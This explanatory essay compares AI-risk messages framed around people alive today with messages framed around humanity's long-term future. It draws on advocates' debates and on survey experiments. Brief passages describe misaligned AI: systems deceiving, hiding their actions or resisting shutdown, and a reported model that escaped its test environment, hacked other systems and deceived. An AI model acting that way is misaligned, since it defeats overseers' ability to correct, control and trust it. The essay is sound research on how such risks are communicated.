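# How persuasive are warnings about AI when they speak of people alive today, and when they speak of humanity's long-term future?

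## What are the two ways of presenting AI risk, and what would it mean for one to persuade better?

Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could drive humanity extinct, or could leave people permanently unable to control what AI systems do. They give two main reasons to care. One is that everyone alive today could die, including the listener. The other is that humanity could lose a very long future and all the people who would have lived in it. The two reasons are compatible, and many people hold both, but a short speech or a headline usually has to lead with one. Researchers can study which one moves audiences more without settling whether the warnings are correct.

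The danger is usually called "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence published that February, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The most discussed cause is misalignment, in which a system ends up with goals that conflict with those of its developers or of society. To keep pursuing those goals, it might give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also give up control on purpose, by releasing systems that act largely on their own. The worst outcomes discussed are the marginalisation and extinction of humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities,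 or that monitoring would catch the problem in time, while others think the chance is high enough to justify preparing now.

### One danger, four messages

A framing is a choice of which reason for acting to present to the listener. The framings in this debate differ in how wide a group of victims they cover. In the present-lives framing, the reason to act is that people now alive, including the listener, could die. The descendants framing is about the listener's children, grandchildren or the next few generations. The long-future framing is about the loss of humanity's long-term potential, or of very many future lives. Researchers often compare these with an everyday-harms framing, which is about harms people already feel or see around them, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

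Suppose a campaigner wants the government to test AI systems before companies release them, and writes versions of a message that differ only in the middle sentence. Each version opens with "AI companies are building systems they may not be able to control" and closes with "The government should test these systems before release".

| Framing | Middle sentence |
|---|---|
| Present-lives | "If control fails, you and everyone you know could die." |
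| Descendants | "If control fails, your children and grandchildren could die." |
| Long-future | "If control fails, humanity could die out, and the countless people who would have come after us will never live." |
| Everyday-harms | "Their products are already taking people's jobs and harming children." |

The present-lives, descendants and long-future sentences can all describe the same event. If an AI system killed everybody in 2035, it would kill the listener and the listener's children, and prevent every later generation from being born. A campaigner who switches between these sentences is emphasizing a different part of the same loss. The everyday-harms sentence changes the event as well as the victims, because it describes unemployment that is already happening rather than deaths that could happen.

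### Where each argument can fail

The long-future framing is based on longtermism, the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. "Strong" longtermism makes it *the* key priority. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 and at first defined it in the strong sense. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) redefined it as the weaker claim, partly for reasons of persuasion. He guessed that most people would probably find the weaker claim attractive, while even supporters of the stronger one tend to find it unintuitive.

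Counting future people greatly increases the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. At about a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The same reduction would save 80 lives in expectation if we counted only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

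The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, illustrated the same gap by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. For someone who counts only the living, nearly all the loss comes in the step from peace to 99%. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much worse, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. He expected most people to disagree.

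Listeners may doubt the two framings for different reasons. Someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones can think an AI catastrophe very improbable and still find the long-future argument strong. But many listeners will not accept that future lives weigh so much. The present-lives argument requires no unusual moral view, but the danger has to look reasonably likely within the listener's own lifetime. The blogger Scott Alexander made the case for the present-lives argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), and he wanted the debate to be about that likelihood.

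### What else changes when the victims change

Bostrom grades the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people, over how many generations), its severity and its probability. In his scheme, the present-lives framing describes a global loss, the descendants framing describes a loss over some generations, and the long-future framing describes a loss over all generations. Persuasion also depends on at least two things that Bostrom didn't need for his purpose, namely when listeners expect the harm and how vividly they can picture it.

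A writer could vary each of these alone, but in practice they change together. Alexander contrasted "you and everyone you know" with descendants in the year 30,000, which changes the victims, the date and the vividness at once (he called his own wording deliberately inflammatory). In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill quoted a message that did well in early testing. In that message, the risk from any single threat in any year might be small, but the odds that "your children or grandchildren" would face one are uncomfortably high. The message never mentions AI, and it combines descendants, a horizon of decades and a high probability, so if people like it, any of the three could be the reason.

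Vividness can matter even when the victims stay the same. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants now found the future dangers much more plausible. The second script also admitted, among other changes, that the subject sounds like science fiction, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the incident alone. Still, if a comparison of framings gives one side a concrete story and the other an abstraction,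 any difference in persuasiveness could easily come from the story.

### "Existential risk" is not the opposite of longtermism

The formal definitions of existential risk already include the long-term future, so it is confusing to set "long-termism" against "existential risk", as Alexander's title does and many advocates have done. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most of that potential lies in the long-term future. Extinction is only one of the four classes in his later paper. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops as far as it could have. A world where people live on indefinitely under AI systems that nobody can control might well qualify. Not every extinction counts, either.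 Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that physics guarantees humanity will end some day, so the catastrophe lies in ending early.

MacAskill observed in 2019 that people tend to take "existential risk" to mean only extinction. Congress used the same meaning in December 2022, when it passed a section of Title 6 of the U.S. Code that defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The section also defines a wider term, global catastrophic risk, which covers events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, whether or not humanity survives them.

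Part of the confusion comes from mixing up when a disaster strikes with how far into the future its losses extend. An AI catastrophe could be ten years away and still deprive humanity of a billion years of history. Somebody who cares only about people alive today can therefore put existential risk first, if the danger this century is large enough and something can be done about it. A longtermist can also spend a career on other things, such as shaping political institutions before they become hard to change. Alexander was contrasting two reasons for worrying about the same event.

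The best-known public warning about AI mentions neither people alive today nor humanity's long-term future. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A reader can take "extinction" as a threat to their own life or as the loss of humanity's future, so we can learn very little from support for the statement about which framing persuades better.

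### What counts as persuading

Calling a message persuasive can mean at least six things. People may like it, agree with its claims, or become more concerned. They may rank AI higher among the most important problems, which is what political scientists mean by salience. They may come to support a particular policy, or they may act by signing a petition, contacting a representative, giving money, or changing jobs.

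People can agree that AI is dangerous without making it a high priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, especially climate change. Some of them may have accepted that the danger was real but ranked it lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 that avoided this ambiguity by measuring separately how large the audience thought the risk was, how confident they were and how high a priority they would give it.

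There is an even wider gap between concern and salience, the importance people give an issue relative to others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. This matters for a campaign because officials and organised interests mostly settle issues among themselves when the public ranks them low. A framing that raises concern from 60% to 70% may not change what a legislature does if people still rank AI below other problems.

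Support for a policy, though, may not need much fear. Participants in Engagious' first round of focus groups backed six safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This evidence is weak on its own, but it suggests that campaigners who want a law could reasonably choose a different message from those who want people to grasp the danger. Action is the hardest outcome to observe. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative, so the answers are predictions of their own behaviour.

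The right measure of persuasion also depends on the audience. For voters, the main measures are how important they consider AI risk and whether they support policies to address it. For machine-learning students, the main measure is their choice of career. Civil servants may have to follow rules about which lives an analysis can count. The more persuasive framing may therefore differ among these groups.

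Advocates are badly placed to guess the answers. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill said that people who have spent years with a set of ideas find it hard to imagine meeting them for the first time, and that small changes of wording can have large effects. He gave the example of saying "We care about the unborn" instead of "We care about future generations".

Researchers have mostly used three kinds of test to compare how persuasive messages are. In a randomised survey experiment, they assign messages by chance and compare the groups' later answers. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, showed 10,800 people headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. In a MaxDiff survey, people see a few messages at a time and repeatedly pick the most and least compelling. Trippenbach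 and colleagues used this method with 1,063 Americans. In a dial test, such as those Engagious ran, focus group members turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can track their approval from moment to moment.

Advocates argued over the two framings for years. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) reviewed the dispute and found that it had taken place almost entirely without data, although most of the questions in it were empirical.

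## Why did advocates argue in 2022 and 2023 over dropping the long-future case?

In early 2022, many people first heard about AI risk through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement had begun with charity for the world's poorest people, but Alexander complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that longtermism was taking up more and more of its branding. He pointed to the Long-Term Future Fund and to the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill was also about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, his book arguing for longtermism to general readers.

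The people who wanted to drop the long-future case mostly approved of the work these funds paid for, but they objected to how newcomers heard about it. A typical introduction began with the moral claim that people thousands of years from now matter as much as people today, and only got to AI later. Someone who rejected that claim might stop listening before learning that AI could kill them.

### The case for leading with the danger

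Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in *Post 45* in February 2022 (Nanda, 2022). He told recruiters to simplify their pitch to "Holy Shit, X-Risk" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thought two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement recommended: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that a pandemic, most likely an engineered one, has at least a 0.1% chance.

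With eight billion people alive, those two thresholds correspond to 80 million and eight million expected deaths, so it's easy to see why Nanda thought the argument didn't need future people. His own estimate for AI was well above the threshold, at 10–20%. But he didn't estimate how much an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would lower the risk. A commenter under *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, the copy of the post on the movement's online forum, pressed him on this, saying that a problem can be enormous without anyone having a good plan for it, and that many people in the field think careless work on AI or pandemics makes things worse.

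Nanda left out the philosophy because he thought a recruiter could get listeners to accept only a few weird ideas. If they would accept only one, he wanted it to be the claim about AI, because people who accept that will mostly agree about what to do, while people who accept only the moral claim may not. Another commenter thought the AI claim was the harder one to get across, since Nanda's shortest case for taking AI risk seriously ran to more than a page, whereas the basic case for longtermism takes a few sentences. The commenter also thought that accepting longtermism makes people more willing to look into extinction risks, so a recruiter could then introduce more weird ideas.

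Nanda and the commenter were partly talking about different audiences. The commenter had in mind people who sign up for a course on effective altruism, who probably enjoy moral philosophy more than most. Nanda worried about the people such a course puts off. By the end of the exchange, they had nearly agreed on a syllabus that would teach the risks first and longtermism afterwards, and would tell students they could work on the risks without being longtermists.

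Alexander reached a similar position in April, apparently without realising how much of it Nanda had already said. He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when most of his readers could expect to still be alive. Cotra's forecast covered only when such AI would arrive, so listeners still have to be persuaded that it would be deadly. Switching from longtermism to existential risk spares listeners a controversial moral premise and moves the argument to how likely we are to die soon. Alexander also expected the switch to make it harder for critics to accuse advocates of neglecting people who are suffering now.

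In August the journalist Matthew Yglesias took the argument to a wider readership with *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a column in his newsletter, Slow Boring. If somebody studying bed nets discovered a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes, they would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to explain the theory of charity that had led them to study bed nets. Similarly, Yglesias thought, the claim that AI may cause extinction within 20 to 40 years is very controversial, but adding that we should try hard to prevent it doesn't make it more controversial.

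The philosophy is still useful because nobody can show doubters an AI that doesn't exist yet, the way a scientist can show them a parasite under a microscope. One commenter on Alexander's post, who also worked on these questions, called the arguments for a high probability of catastrophe "brittle" and said that their own estimate came more from a feeling built up over years, which is hard to pass on to a stranger. The commenter also pointed out that if the long-term future counts, AI remains one of the most important problems even when the chance of catastrophe over 30 years is only one in a thousand, but that the case at those odds is much less clear if only the near term counts.

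### Recruits who don't care for philosophy

For a retreat in July 2022, Claire Zabel, who led a grantmaking team at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a memo on recruitment, which she published in June 2023. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of their movement and then learning that AI might soon threaten everyone. She thought that inventing effective altruism and longtermism to recruit help would strike them as overcomplicated, and that they would just try to convince people that the danger was large and close.

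Zabel suspected that the existing approach was losing capable people who found it too philosophical or too utilitarian. They might agree with the ideas but then do something they found more exciting. She also thought the world had changed since the approach took shape. AI had visibly improved, more credible people were worried about it, and COVID-19 had made disasters on that scale easier to imagine.

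The best evidence against Zabel's argument came from her own experience. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or pandemics who had come in through the risk framing alone, and a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. When she published the memo, she added that the first observation had seemed truer in 2022 than it did in 2023. Neither observation is strong evidence about which pitch is better, because the movement had spent most of a decade recruiting with one of them. Zabel seems to have recognized this, since she asked for more experiments and a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, and wanted to keep the older route open.

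A commenter on Alexander's post who often talked to newcomers had the opposite impression. The commenter said newcomers took the basic ideas of longtermism seriously much more readily than the idea that AI might personally kill them. These reactions sometimes flipped after more thought, the commenter added, because longtermism leads to strange conclusions while expert opinion makes AI look more frightening. If so, the better opening might depend on how much time the recruiter has with a newcomer.

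### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied in the comments under Alexander's post, after the first reviews of his book were out. He wanted advocates to try a variety of messages that they believed, see which ones caught on, and improve those. He didn't claim that longtermism was the best opening for everybody. He said that the best wording for a conversation may be wrong for a tweet, and that even two similar podcast audiences respond to different things.

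He also doubted that existential risk was easier to promote. He cited an early message test in which the two ideas did about equally well with the educated public, and noted that most of the press about his book had been friendly. AI risk, by contrast, seemed to annoy a lot of people, who saw it as a hobby of technology executives or as a doomsday cult. Since most people in the field think most existential risk comes from AI, a pitch about existential risk quickly turns into a pitch about AI.

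Friendly press reviews are weak evidence about whether longtermism helps a reader accept AI risk, because AI takeover is only a small part of the book. Someone replying to MacAskill argued that people who are going to work on AI risk have to accept the arguments about AI at some stage anyway, so putting longtermism first just adds a step.

MacAskill also objected that advocates should promote their goals rather than the means to them. A longtermist's goal is a good long-term future, and reducing extinction risk is one means to it. If circumstances change, people who share the goal can switch to other means, but people who have only heard about the means may stick with them or lose interest. He gave the example of people who are told to eat less meat for their health and may swap beef for chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes many chickens to replace one cow. He also argued that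 the 1970s campaign against nuclear power left environmentalists hating one of the best clean technologies available.

MacAskill then described how the simpler pitch could go wrong with AI. Engineers might learn to control AI systems, and somebody might then use those systems to lock in bad values permanently. People who had joined to prevent extinction might think the job was done because humanity would survive, but he believed that a large part of the future's expected value is lost this way. People who care only about the present generation might also learn how powerful AI could be, decide that disaster was unlikely, and push for faster progress so they could enjoy the benefits themselves. Or AI progress might slow sharply over the next ten years, in which case the recruits would drift away and the people who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

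The scenario about faster progress is the strongest of these, because it follows from the present-lives framing itself. If AI could cure the diseases of old age, then people alive now will die in each year of delay who could have been saved. A delay of a few decades matters very little compared with a billion-year future. One commenter illustrated this with a deliberately extreme example, in which an AI has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everybody and a near-certainty of wonderful results, but waiting a century would cut the danger to one in a quadrillion. Someone who counts only the living would switch it on, while a longtermist would wait. So an advocate who wants AI companies to slow down, and who argues only from present lives, needs the audience to believe that the danger is fairly high, because people who think it is tiny may reasonably want the companies to speed up.

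Nanda had already accepted a version of MacAskill's worry. He admitted that a movement built on his pitch might fail to notice the next important problem, just as a movement built only on fighting poverty might never have taken up AI. He was willing to take that risk to get more people working on AI and pandemics.

### Does the case work without future people?

Nanda and Alexander both assumed that anyone who believed the danger was real would make it a priority, whatever they thought about future generations. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested that assumption by estimating the cost of different ways to save the life of someone alive today.

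Eli Lifland started from an old estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the danger from AI by a hundredth, and assumed the spending would have to last 30 years. He put the total danger at 10%, so the full $3 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save eight million people in expectation, at $375 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the best global health charities save a life for about $4,500. Campaigns for farmed animals came to about $450 for the equivalent of one human life.

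Taken at face value, these figures favour AI even if future people count for nothing, but Lifland treated causes within a factor of ten or even a hundred of each other as roughly equal because the inputs were so uncertain. Estimates in the comments under Nanda's post varied widely. One commenter supposed that it would cost $100 billion to cut extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point and arrived at $1,780 per life, even after counting seven generations of victims. Another expected the next $10 billion to cut the risk by about a full percentage point, which works out at $125 per life with only the present population counted. Nobody had good evidence for either guess. If we count 10¹⁶ future lives, as Bostrom did, AI comes out far ahead on both. Longtermism therefore matters to a donor who compares causes numerically.

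Alexander had made a similar calculation, valuing a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at about 7,000 present lives, which would cost roughly $30 million to save through good charities. He thought $30 million could probably buy a much bigger reduction in risk. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious, since that rate of return was within a factor of three of what some funders were aiming for.

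In the discussion that followed, Alexander questioned whether the comparison mattered for persuasion. He said ordinary people won't calculate when asked whether they would rather stop everyone they love from dying or get bigger cages for chickens. Yglesias objected that prioritising is "a little bit fake". He wrote five columns a week, and devoting more of them to AI would only have bored his readers. He also gave a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health, so the two causes weren't competing for the same resource.

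Both replies are convincing for voters and newspaper readers, who give up very little by supporting safety tests for AI. They are less convincing for the people Lifland most wanted to reach. A graduate who could spend a career on either AI or malaria has to choose one, and may want to know whether the case for AI depends on people who haven't been born.

### Whose reasons are honest?

Lifland also thought it somewhat dishonest to pitch AI risk purely on its short-term effects if the speaker cares about it largely because extinction would be worse than even billions of deaths. Alexander admitted that he held something like this view. He had written in his original post that philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so, and recommended the short-term framing for talking to everyone else.

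When Nanda said that AI might kill people alive today, he was giving his actual reason. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, including that of people who don't exist yet), gave more weight to people alive now, and didn't call himself a longtermist. If MacAskill had made the same argument, he would have been giving a reason he believed but didn't consider the main one, and he said that plans of that sort made him nervous.

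Zabel thought the existing approach was dishonest in a different way. Recruiters introduced people to general ideas about doing good while fairly confident that those people would end up working on existential risk. She found this "a bit dicey" and thought recruits who had come for something else might feel let down.

An advocate who worries about both people alive today and future generations can surely lead with either reason. But leaving one out starts to look deceptive when hearing it would change what the listener supports. Suppose an advocate wants to delay AI by 30 years, mainly for the sake of future generations, and tells a 70-year-old only that AI might kill her. She may not realise that the delay would also deprive her of any cure that AI might have found in time.

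### The statement and the book

Three days before Zabel published her memo, the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on extinction. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed.

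The statement was 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and about what to do, and that a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures but few from the leading AI companies. The new statement gave neither a remedy nor a moral reason for preventing extinction, and both omissions widened the coalition. It compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but not with climate change. Some commenters under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the effective altruist forum, thought this was shrewd, because mentioning climate change would have invited attacks from both left and right in the United States.

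The statement probably did more to make an existing opinion respectable than to persuade signatories of a new one. Hendrycks described it as a "coming-out" for people who had already been worried in private. According to its short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks.

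The reaction partly tests Alexander's three expectations. He was right that people could acknowledge the danger without accepting a contested moral premise, since hundreds of experts did. He was too optimistic about avoiding the charge of neglecting people who suffer now. Sceptics said they worried more about biased and incorrect answers from existing systems, even though the statement never mentioned future people and Hendrycks had said that present harms needed attention too. The objections also didn't focus on the probability of dying. According to a comment under the announcement, the most common complaint on the technology forum Hacker News was that AI companies wanted regulation to shut out competitors. That complaint was about who was giving the warning, so talking about different victims probably wouldn't have prevented it.

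The present-lives framing appeared in its bluntest form two years later. By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had turned to raising the alarm after about two decades of technical research. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that one of MIRI's founders had announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. After ChatGPT came out, MIRI's staff became a little more hopeful, because policymakers had started to discuss extinction. MIRI (2024) then set out to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

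In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they deny exaggerating. Their title states this outcome without giving a probability. Advocates who are that confident can argue for action from the deaths of people alive today, without counting future generations. But their whole case then depends on a factual claim that many experts reject. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Albergotti, for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), that the tone might put some people off, but he thought that somebody had to say it and see how the world responded.

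This time the debate did turn to the question Alexander had wanted it to address, which was whether the case for doom had been made. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence. They had a stake in the dispute, since critics had accused them of doing work that would destroy the world. Kraus also focused on whether the case had been made.

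Soares thought the early response to the book showed that bluntness works. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before the book came out, he reported approaching about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers he asked declined to comment, and he had no version with a gentler title to compare it with. MIRI (2025) later reported that the book had become a *New York Times* bestseller, which is good evidence that people noticed it but much weaker evidence that they agreed with it.

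Soares was annoyed by people who believed that AI could kill everyone but talked to politicians about smaller dangers, such as AI helping Iran to build a nuclear weapon. Their approach, which he was arguing against, had little to do with the long-term future. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped to write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, whereas Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what it was for. He conceded that the outcome fitted both views. His friend warmed to the blunt approach after seeing the endorsements, but pointed out that success in 2025 wouldn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

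### Which predictions can be judged now

The slowdown MacAskill worried about has not happened so far. More than four of his ten years have passed, and AI has improved very quickly, so the people who warned about it have not had to explain why progress stalled.

MacAskill's worry that listeners would want to speed AI up is harder to assess. Roose noticed in 2023 that many of the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were "furiously racing" to build the technology, so believing in the danger clearly doesn't stop people from building AI. But these leaders had held their concerns privately for some time, and there is no sign that a simplified pitch turned them into accelerationists. Testing MacAskill's claim would require following people who first heard about AI risk as a threat to their own lives, and comparing their later views with those of people who came to it through longtermism.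 Such a study could also show whether the first group neglects the other ways of losing a good future.

Zabel had expected the effective altruist introduction to seem increasingly out of place as AI advanced and more prominent people warned about it. The statement and the book both reached large audiences without that introduction, which fits her expectation. Advocates also had other reasons to change their approach. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022 and damaged the reputation of the movement he had funded. ChatGPT came out the same month, and after that it was much easier to persuade people that AI mattered, whichever argument advocates used.

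## Do ordinary people care about those who will live in the far future?

Nanda and Alexander wanted to lead with the danger because they expected many listeners to reject the moral premise of longtermism. Seth Herd (2024) went further in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, writing that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about the danger from AI should focus on the near term. He thought this was obvious from talking to people and watching politics and the economy, and he cited no surveys.

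Psychologists have asked thousands of people whether they care about future generations, and the answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question. Most people say that future generations matter, but saying so requires no sacrifice. Far fewer treat future people as the equals of people alive today when helping one group means not helping the other. Researchers have rarely asked anyone to give something up, and people who would choose future generations in a hypothetical may still refuse to pay higher taxes for them.

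### How far ahead concern reaches

Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) surveyed 499 Americans for *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Respondents placed the present generation and each of the next 50 on a diagram of their "moral circle", where the innermost ring scored 3 and anything outside the circle scored 0. A generation meant everyone born within a 25-year period. On average, their concern reached zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. Respondents also said that society should consider about 17 future generations when making collective decisions, and that elected officials should consider about 16 when making laws.

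These averages don't show how strongly respondents disagreed. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was 21 generations for the diagram, on a scale that stopped at 50. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have given a standard deviation of about 15, so many respondents must have been near one end or the other. Some people's concern ended within a few generations, while others' never did. Perhaps few Americans hold the 700-year view that the average suggests.

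*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) used the same diagram and found a much shorter horizon. The study separated out the roughly one in five participants whose concern for future people stays high however distant those people are. Among everyone else, the average score dropped below 1, the value of the outermost ring, at the eighth generation, about 200 years from now. This is compatible with the 28 generations in the later survey, because most people's concern becomes faint at seven generations, while the average person's concern ends at 28.

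The wording and format of the question also affect the answers. In the 2025 study, Law and colleagues introduced their question about collective decisions by telling people that protecting the world for future generations is "a universal value that most people share". That should push answers up, but the average was only about ten generations. The 2026 survey left out this introduction and allowed answers from 0 to 50, and the result was 17. Respondents may have taken the 50-generation range as a hint about what answer is normal. The finding that concern declines with distance is much more reliable than any particular number of generations.

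For the 2026 survey, Law and colleagues also asked a second group of 499 people to guess how the average American would answer. They guessed that concern would run out after 21 generations, seven fewer than the first group had reported. The researchers conclude that Americans underestimate one another's concern, and in The Conversation (2026) two of them suggested that this is because people rarely voice it in everyday conversation, the media or politics. But the first group may have exaggerated its concern, since caring about future generations sounds admirable, and the second group's guesses may be closer to what people really feel.

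Americans also say they want institutions that protect future people. In *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future generations*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) surveyed national samples of about 1,000 adults, weighted to match the population. They found broad support in both parties for 20 such institutions and policies, though people vastly underestimated this support. When the researchers told participants how popular the measures were, their own support rose. The researchers also cite surveys by Martínez and Winter as evidence that people want the law to protect future generations.

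Law, Gittle and colleagues chose the 20 measures from a list of 50 partly by how much support each had received in pilot studies, so the results don't show how popular such measures are in general. Some policies that governments have adopted for future generations, such as required cuts in non-renewable energy, also help people alive now, so a voter could support them without thinking about anyone born after 2100.

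### When future people compete with present ones

The diagram lets a respondent give every generation the highest rating. In a supplementary study, Law and colleagues removed that option by giving people 100 points of moral concern to divide between the present generation and the next 100. An impartial person would give each generation about one point. On average, participants gave more than half of their points to the present generation.

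*The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off more precisely. The study asked 489 Americans to choose between a 50% chance of saving one person today and some chance of saving one person in the future. It varied the second chance from 0% to 100% and recorded the level at which each participant switched to saving the future person. Another 499 Americans faced the same choice with ten future people instead of one.

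| When the future people live | Chance required to save one future person | Chance required to save ten future people |
|---|---|---|
| In 100 years | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| In 1,000 years | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| In 10,000 years | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| In 100,000 years | 65.5% | 62.7% |

Moving the rescue from 100 years in the future to 100,000 raised the chance of success that participants required by only seven to eleven percentage points. The number of lives also mattered surprisingly little. Someone who needs a 58.4% chance of saving one future person, compared with 50% for a person today, values the future life at about 86% of the present one. At that rate, a chance of about 6% should be enough when ten future lives are at stake, but participants required 51.8%.

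If multiplying the number of victims by ten hardly affects people's choices, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives probably won't affect them much either. Alexander's remark that ordinary people won't calculate seems right, at least for this experiment.

The averages include only participants with a clear switching point at every distance, 154 of the 489 and 203 of the 499. They probably exclude anyone who always chose the present person or always chose the future ones. When Law and colleagues reversed the question and varied the chance of saving the *present* person, more people gave usable answers and the bias towards the present looked stronger. In that version, participants valued a 50% chance of saving one person in 100,000 years about as much as a 22% chance of saving one person now.

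A commenter under Herd's post distinguished two reasons for discounting the future. People may care less about those who live later, or they may care equally but doubt that anything we do now will reach them. The experiment partly separates these reasons by stating the chance of success. Participants still demanded better odds for future people, which suggests that they care less about them. But they may not have believed the stated odds, since it is hard to imagine how anyone could know that they had a 50% chance of saving a particular person in the year 102,000.

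Doubt plays some part. In later experiments, Law and colleagues found that people felt more obligation towards the far future, and more strongly supported policies that benefit it, when they were more certain that action would work. So a campaigner using the long-future framing may gain more from explaining how testing AI systems would prevent a catastrophe than from citing a larger number of people it would save.

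### Would it matter if future people never existed?

Most of these studies ask about people who will exist and whom we could help or harm. Extinction is different because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone can think it very wrong to leave nuclear waste for the people of 2500 and still not care whether anyone is alive then. For the long-future framing to persuade them, listeners therefore have to care about future generations and also think it would be bad if those generations never existed.

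Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Yet 78% of them thought human extinction would be bad. They may have been thinking mostly of the people it would kill.

The researchers tested this with Parfit's comparison, changing his 99% of people killed to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Without a prompt, only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans thought that going from 80% killed to everyone killed was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% killed. (These figures cover people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, as most did.) The share rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States among participants who read a short reminder that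 humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. It reached 77% and 67% among those who read a third version, which described a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

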